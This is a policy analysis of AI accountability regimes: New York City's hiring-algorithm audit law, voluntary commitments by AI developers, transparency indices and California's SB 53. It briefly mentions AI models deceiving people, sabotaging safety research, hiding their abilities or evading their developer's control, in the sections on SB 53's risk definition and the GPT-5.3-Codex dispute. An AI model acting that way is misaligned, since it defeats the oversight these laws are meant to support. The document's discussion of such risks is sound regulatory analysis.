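New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted it in late 2021 and, after two delays, began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. It applies to software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion, for example by scoring or ranking them. The law is an accountability rule because an independent auditor must test the software. It also imposes transparency duties, since the employer must publish the results and warn applicants that it uses the software. Employers post their results without a prior government inspection, unlike Los Angeles restaurants, which post the hygiene grades inspectors give them.

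### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it to employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online, with the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and explain what the tool assesses. Most employers rent these tools from vendors, who hold the model and its training data, but the law places the duties on employers and employment agencies.

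An audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), illustrate the main calculation with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

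$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it requires an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 to publish the result but lets the employer keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

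The pressure to improve is therefore supposed to come from the risk of a discrimination case and from applicants who go elsewhere. But applicants have little leverage, because employers need not offer a human review unless another law requires an alternative, for instance because of a disability. Someone who objects to the tool can often only choose not to apply.

Employers that break the law face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, but they can complain to the city through its 311 hotline or DCWP's website. DCWP asks them for the tool's name and type, which they are unlikely to know if the employer never mentioned the tool. Complaints therefore work less well against employers that don't disclose their tools.

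### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% therefore needs no audit, unless it lets the score overrule the interview. Another employer using the same tool with those weights reversed does need one. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and busy managers may not stick to them.

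*Null Compliance* points out that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer that decides its tool is exempt. Industry lobbying helped shape the law's definition of covered tools, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. Most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, about as long as a dedicated applicant might spend. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising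 jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The students probably missed some documents that were posted but hard to find. Employers put them in website footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, and students who found nothing had often clicked through 17 or more pages. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email, which the law allows. The count of 13 notices is therefore a minimum.

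Only 14 of the 267 employers hiring in the city had published an audit, but the researchers could not conclude that the other 95% broke the law, because they did not know how many of the employers used a covered tool. They call this "null compliance." An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to post. Assuming all 14 audits came from employers that used covered tools, the compliance rate would be 70% if there were 20 such employers and 7% if there were 200.

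Even the 14 are uncertain, because some employers may have published voluntarily. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law had changed that company's conduct, but someone checking its website could not have distinguished the change from evasion.

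Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They compared this with an industry report's finding that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap makes widespread evasion plausible, but it doesn't show what share of companies break the rule, because software that only stores applications is exempt. New York has no register of hiring tools like the one for clinical trials, so researchers have no list of tools to check for missing audits.

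### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

Some employers paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, according to several auditors interviewed for a companion study that *Null Compliance* cites. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and employers with fairer tools may be more willing to buy audits. But together with the auditors' accounts, the figures fit selective publication better than a market of mostly fair tools.

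The law gives employers a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. The maximum penalty for one violation that lasts all year is $1,500 times 365, or $547,500. *Null Compliance* compares this with the cost of federal enforcement or a private discrimination case, which can be much larger. A published audit with a low impact ratio would be evidence in either. The expected penalty is also lower than the maximum, because an employer is fined only if the city catches the violation. With a 1% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, the expected penalty is $5,475 a year. Under the compliance formula, an employer is then better off not publishing if the expected loss from disclosure is more than $5,475.

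The city might be able to impose much larger fines, because the statute does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If DCWP could fine an employer $1,500 for each applicant, an employer that screened 1,000 people without an audit could owe $1.5 million for a single day. A court would have to accept that reading, and it would deter employers only if they believed DCWP might try it.

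Employers' legal risk from discrimination law has changed since 2023. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. Impact ratios measure this kind of disparity, so employers now have less to fear from federal agencies. But in December 2025 New York State added disparate-impact claims to its Human Rights Law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State courts had largely accepted such claims already, so the change probably matters more as a signal than as a new source of liability.

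Vendors may be liable too. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff, who had applied for over 150 jobs through Workday's platform, alleges that its software discriminated against older applicants, among others. In 2024 a federal court let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Local Law 144 would not require Workday to arrange an audit. The required audits also leave out age, the ground on which the court conditionally certified a collective action in 2025.

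### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and extracting data, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. DCWP kept no public collection. When an audit came up for renewal, some employers and auditors replaced the old one with the new one at the same web address, so people could check whether the tool had become fairer only if they had a saved copy of the old audit.

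The audits were weak evidence of fairness. Most reported results that met the four-fifths rule, but many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the published ratios leave them out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women who state their sex, a ratio of 0.9. Another 20 men and 20 women do not state their sex, and the tool advances 15 of those men and 5 of those women. With everyone counted, the tool advances 65 of 120 men and 50 of 120 women, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold. In other cases, counting the missing applicants could make the tool look fairer. Gerchick and colleagues conclude only that the tools could often be in violation once the missing data are considered.

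DCWP made this gap harder to close by forbidding auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex with software or statistical estimates. There is a case for the ban, since a wrong guess about race could distort the ratio as much as a missing answer. But if an employer has too little data of its own, DCWP lets the auditor use "test data", for which it has set no requirements. The auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were filling different kinds of jobs. A tool with bad results for women at one company can then pass because its results for women at the others are good.

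DCWP also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is defensible for a single small employer, since in a group of five applicants one decision moves the selection rate by 20 percentage points. It makes less sense for a large pooled dataset, where 2% could be thousands of people.

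Gerchick and colleagues also object that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. For example, an audit of a scoring tool counts who scores above the median, but an employer with 1,000 applicants might interview only the top 20. Women could make up half of the people above the median and almost none of the top 20.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Comptroller's staff had called 311 with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Someone at the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in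 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their firm sells advice on these audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

DCWP received very few complaints in those two years and did not check whether the hotline was capturing them, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The low number is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often did not know a tool had screened them, and most who called would have reached the wrong office.

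DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the difference suggests that DCWP's reviewers did not know what to look for. They had not used the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

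The choice of companies was a more basic weakness. DCWP took the 32 from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists could not include a company that had posted nothing, so the review could find problems only in published audits.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak because DCWP had hardly looked at employers that published nothing. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential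 violations the Comptroller had found. Better handling of complaints will do little about employers whose applicants do not know what to complain about.

DCWP's capacity has grown since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor planned to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. A new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists has an initial budget of $4 million. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), DCWP and two other city agencies announced in October that a company cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale's examples of tougher enforcement include a $131.5 million settlement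 with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, but no penalty under Local Law 144.

### Statute or agency

Sources disagree about how much DCWP could have done under the existing law. *Null Compliance* maintains that the statute gives it no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the Comptroller found that it could enforce the law proactively and rarely did. The disagreement matters less for audits published on careers pages, which anyone can read. DCWP could have checked every audit it found and noted when each was due for renewal. It would need internal records to prove that an employer with no published audit uses a covered tool. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses that power mainly under the city's consumer protection law.

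DCWP was therefore to blame for the superficial reviews, the neglected complaints, and the loose rules on test data and pooling. It shares the blame for the definition with the city council, which wrote the vague phrase "substantially assist". DCWP then turned that phrase into a test that depends on weights only the employer knows.

The statute exempted vendors, set no minimum ratio and gave applicants no right to sue. It also let an employer decide that its tool was exempt without telling anyone, a gap that the agency cannot fully correct through enforcement. A modest amendment could require every employer that uses software to assess applicants to post either an audit or a signed statement of why it does not need one. Anyone could then see when an employer had broken the law by posting neither, and the city could penalise false statements. Employers would still control the facts behind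 those statements, so DCWP would need to inspect some of them.

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen to require notices but no bias audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a standard that New York's statute lacks. Connecticut's law, which borrows from New York's, takes effect in October 2027. National Law Review describes the Connecticut law's definition of covered tools as broad, including those whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. An applicant in Connecticut who receives no notice will still not know whether the employer used no tool, used one that did not count as a substantial factor, or broke the law.

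## Voluntary promises by AI developers

Until recently, most AI developers, unlike New York's employers, did not risk a fine if they published nothing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, told a California working group in 2025 that most of the industry's transparency came from voluntary commitments. Two groups of researchers have measured what companies disclosed under such commitments, which gives a baseline for judging what a law adds.

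### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining promises were to publish reports on each model's abilities and limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

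*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each taken from the wording of the promises. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores at first and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

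The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where most scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 23%, because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and at 100% in another. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws.

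A few of the individual tests had even lower pass rates. No company showed that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. The best result, 92% for marking audio and images, is inflated because companies with no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%.

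All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting of capabilities to market forces, since it also advertises the models.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company could protect its model weights very well and still score zero because it disclosed nothing, and it might have a good security reason for that. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two-thirds of the points for weight security, so other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

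The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what the companies do. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six large developers, averaged 74%, and the rest averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since companies will prefer to volunteer for commitments they already meet.

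### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is a broader measure. It scores developers of foundation models, the large models that companies build into many products, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the model itself, how people use it, and the resources that go into it, such as data and computing power. The index's stated aim is to encourage developers to share more information, so it is also an attempt to apply pressure through reputation.

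| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports; the researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The jump in 2024 owed a lot to a change in method. The indicators stayed the same, but researchers now asked companies to report on each one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of 19 companies did so, disclosing new information on about 17 indicators each on average. Some of this information was easy to give, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its training data. Still, companies provided it within a few months, in response to a questionnaire with no legal force.

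The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the test and the mix of companies changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. Its scoring was also stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49.

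Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025. A harder test would lower every company's score, but it would not reverse the order unless the new questions happened to cover what those two companies withhold.

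Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six prominent companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI, but did not score the rest. Microsoft, which took part in 2024, declined in 2025 and received no score. A company that expects a low score can therefore sometimes avoid one by not submitting a report.

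Companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, and who uses their models and with what effects. On average they earned 9 of 34 points for disclosing information about the resources behind a model, compared with 14 of 30 for the model itself and 18 of 36 for its use. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. The liability term in the compliance formula is an obvious explanation for the secrecy about training data, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

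Companies usually publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but rarely with enough detail for anyone to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had seen the questions in training.

The type of customer a company serves seems to have some effect on how much it discloses. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers may ask what is in a product before a contract is signed. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company in the index, finished in the middle. These four companies earned about five times as many points for disclosing resources as the others did. But all four had also written their own reports, compared with three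 of the other nine companies, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that did so scored considerably higher. The evidence is more consistent with a market that allows suppliers to be open than with one that forces them to be.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index also all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reward for a high one. If so, the minimum a developer must disclose to protect its reputation depends on what the other large developers disclose, and they can all disclose less together without any standing out.

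### Promises under competitive pressure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, along with Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was much easier to check than most of the promises made to the White House, because it specified a document and a deadline, and anyone could see which signatories had not published a framework.

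A count of published frameworks would still overstate what the summit achieved, because Anthropic had published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before signing the promise. Signing also indicates little about a company's general openness. Mistral and xAI both signed but finished among the bottom three in the 2025 index. California has since made the promise a legal duty for large frontier developers.

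In 2023 Google promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, before publishing the model's report. The promise's wording lets a company argue that a preview or an experiment is not yet a real release, even though the risks begin when people start using the model. Wang and colleagues had given Google 86% for public reporting, using documents from before the end of 2024. A good score at one date is weak evidence that a company will keep its promise at the next launch.

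CDT cites press coverage of Google's reports as evidence that competitive pressure was leading companies to disclose less, and expects the temptation to grow as models improve. A more capable model earns more, so each week spent waiting for its safety report loses the company more revenue. It may also have more dangerous abilities, which are embarrassing to describe. In the compliance formula, the cost of preparing a disclosure and the loss from publishing it therefore both increase, and the increase is largest for the models that outsiders most need to know about.

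In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company did so to avoid slowing development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for this change, since a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses money and influence, and the public may be little safer. But developers in a close race are the most tempted to neglect safety, so the exception removes the pledge where it would have mattered most. Because the policy was public, outsiders could see that Anthropic had weakened it, but they could not hold the company to the old version.

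### Journalists in place of a regulator

Bad publicity could deter AI developers as a fine would, if it harmed them enough. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) use game theory to work out when it would. Their model includes developers, users, regulators and commentators, such as journalists. A developer can build a safe product or a cheaper, unsafe one. A commentator tells users whether to adopt the product, and can either investigate it first or guess.

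In the model, an investigation costs *c<sub>I</sub>* and always finds the truth. A guess is free but wrong with probability *p<sub>w</sub>*. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by *b<sub>I</sub>*, and a wrong one damages it by *c<sub>w</sub>*. If every user follows the recommendations, an investigator ends up with *b<sub>I</sub>* − *c<sub>I</sub>* and a guesser, on average, with (1 − *p<sub>w</sub>*)*b<sub>I</sub>* − *p<sub>w</sub>c<sub>w</sub>*. Investigating is the better choice only when

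$$c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)$$

A commentator who guesses whether a product is safe loses, on average, the chance of being wrong times the sum of the praise missed and the damage suffered. While an investigation costs less than this expected loss, commentators investigate, and users hear about every unsafe product and avoid it. Developers then build safely if a sale is worth more than the extra cost of safety, and the outcome is no worse if regulators do nothing. Once an investigation costs more than the expected loss, commentators guess. If their guesses are no better than a coin toss, a safe product is as likely to get a bad recommendation as an unsafe one, and developers have no reason to pay for safety unless a regulator punishes them.

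Suppose half of all guesses are wrong, and the gain from a correct recommendation and the damage from a wrong one are both 1. The threshold is also 1. If only 40% of users follow the recommendations, the threshold falls to 0.4, since commentators gain nothing from users who ignore them. If everyone follows the recommendations but only 10% of guesses are wrong, the threshold falls to 0.2. Scrutiny can therefore lapse in an industry that usually behaves well, because a commentator who calls everything safe will rarely be wrong.

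Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The simulated commentators investigated when the reputational gain was large enough, much as the equations predict. This is weak support for the equations, because the language models were given a table of payoffs, which real editors don't have.

Investigating frontier AI developers probably takes a lot of work. Wan and colleagues needed a year to produce their index, even though they were mostly collecting and scoring what companies were willing to disclose. AI agents may make the search easier. One that they built found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information that the team had found on eight. Neither people nor agents can find a safety test that a company has kept secret. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that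 developers and regulators should both be more transparent, which would make them easier to investigate. On that view, press scrutiny depends partly on disclosure rules and cannot simply replace them.

The model also assumes that unsafe products disappoint the people who use them. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fits severe risks poorly, because an AI system that helps a stranger make a biological weapon may still be excellent for its other customers. Customers benefit directly from documents that help them choose and use a product, and companies publish many of these voluntarily. But customers have much less reason to demand proof that the developer protects people who are not its customers.

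### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems.
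- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company acts on them.

The third layer goes beyond most earlier promises because it brings in someone who may disagree with the company. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator examines. The companies agreed to meet to develop shared standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

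The accord is not legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it is not a new law. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts this self-policing with Trump's June 2026 order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Trump has also created a federal task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

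Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is fairly well suited to its signatories, since it concerns companies that train or deploy frontier models. It is less precise, because it does not define the "robust" controls it calls for. It is weakest on verification, because the reports go to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. A signatory that never hires an auditor may therefore look the same from outside as one that hires a strict auditor and fixes every fault. Each company could easily remove that doubt by publishing its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the latest assessment.

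## California's frontier AI law and its followers in New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law gives legal force to the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a company under the law for breaking its plan. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws with different ways of catching violations.

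### What companies must publish

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it meets a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties of each group in its analysis of the bill. Developers must publish some documents and send others to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency.

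| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Everyone |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Everyone |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the model report | Large frontier developers | Everyone |
| Summarise the risks of using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | OES, in confidence |
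| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | OES, in confidence |

The basic report includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue does not count as large, so it can complete the report without mentioning risks. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information, so a company that already published system cards may have had little to change.

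The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, so the definition excludes a chatbot that harms many people one at a time. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

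The law clearly covers OpenAI, but it may be unclear whether it covers a smaller developer. That depends on computing power, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies are especially secretive about. If a smaller developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, which is another case of null compliance. The threshold may also miss dangerous models. In the text of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

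A developer that uses a powerful model only in its own research, without releasing it, does not have to publish a model report. SB 53 covers this gap by requiring large developers to send OES confidential summaries of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Confidentiality lowers *L*, the loss from disclosure in the compliance formula, so it should make the summaries franker, but it also leaves OES as their only outside reader. According to the Assembly committee, OES must provide a way to submit the summaries and keep them secure, but the committee mentions no duty to evaluate them.

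### How a company's own plan binds it

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe, in a safety framework, its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet, so a developer could describe a weak approach to all ten subjects and still comply.

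The legal force comes from two other provisions, which require a large developer to implement and comply with whatever it has published and forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. For example, a developer's framework might promise that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release. Skipping the test would have brought bad publicity in 2025, and since January 2026 it has also been a violation of state law. Anyone may be able to spot the violation by comparing the framework with the model report, which must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

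If a framework promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the developer can skip the test and still comply with it. A precise promise therefore creates legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids, and the law offers no reward for precision. Over several years, this could make frameworks less informative than they were when companies wrote them voluntarily. Customers and journalists may press for more detail, but they did not press very hard in the voluntary period.

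A developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer might therefore be able to relax a rule, release a model the next day and announce the change four weeks later. The law would allow the kind of change Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, as long as the company published its justification.

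The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception has a sensible purpose. Developers have to describe risks that nobody understands well, and a company that fears punishment for every honest mistake will write as little as possible. But the exception makes ambiguity more useful to a company, which can argue that its reading of an unclear sentence was reasonable.

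Developers may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention rule helps investigators more than the public, because the Attorney General can at least ask for the unredacted version.

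### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

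OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, a conclusion it based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

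Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and said OpenAI should have settled any doubt about the wording before the release. This last criticism seems right whichever reading is correct, because OpenAI published its clarification with the model that benefited from it, and an earlier one would have been more persuasive.

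The dispute shows how hard a case under SB 53 could be even when the facts are mostly public. The Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the framework, which OpenAI worded itself, required the safeguards regardless of autonomy. If that failed, he would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI chose and could dismiss as inconclusive.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Other developers cannot tell whether the office examined the complaint and found nothing wrong or never looked into it, so they learn little about how precisely they must follow their own plans.

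### A fine of up to $1 million

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September 2026, but relied on unnamed sources. Even for a company with just $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. By comparison, a large American hospital that hides its prices for a year can owe about $2 million.

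Suppose a promised safety test would delay a launch by a week and cost a company of OpenAI's size 1% of that week's revenue. With annual revenue of $20 billion, that is about $3.8 million. A developer certain to be caught and fined for one violation would still save money by skipping the test. Better detection was the more efficient remedy for the invented company in the earlier example, but it therefore cannot be enough on its own here.

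The total could be higher if one decision produced several violations. Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the breach. The main deterrent is probably still a public court case, which could worry customers, investors and other regulators. SB 53 therefore depends heavily on the Attorney General's willingness to sue.

### The first year

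There is very little public evidence of how well companies have complied. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had published a framework and released a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, but both OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing system cards before the law existed, so these documents alone do not show what the law added.

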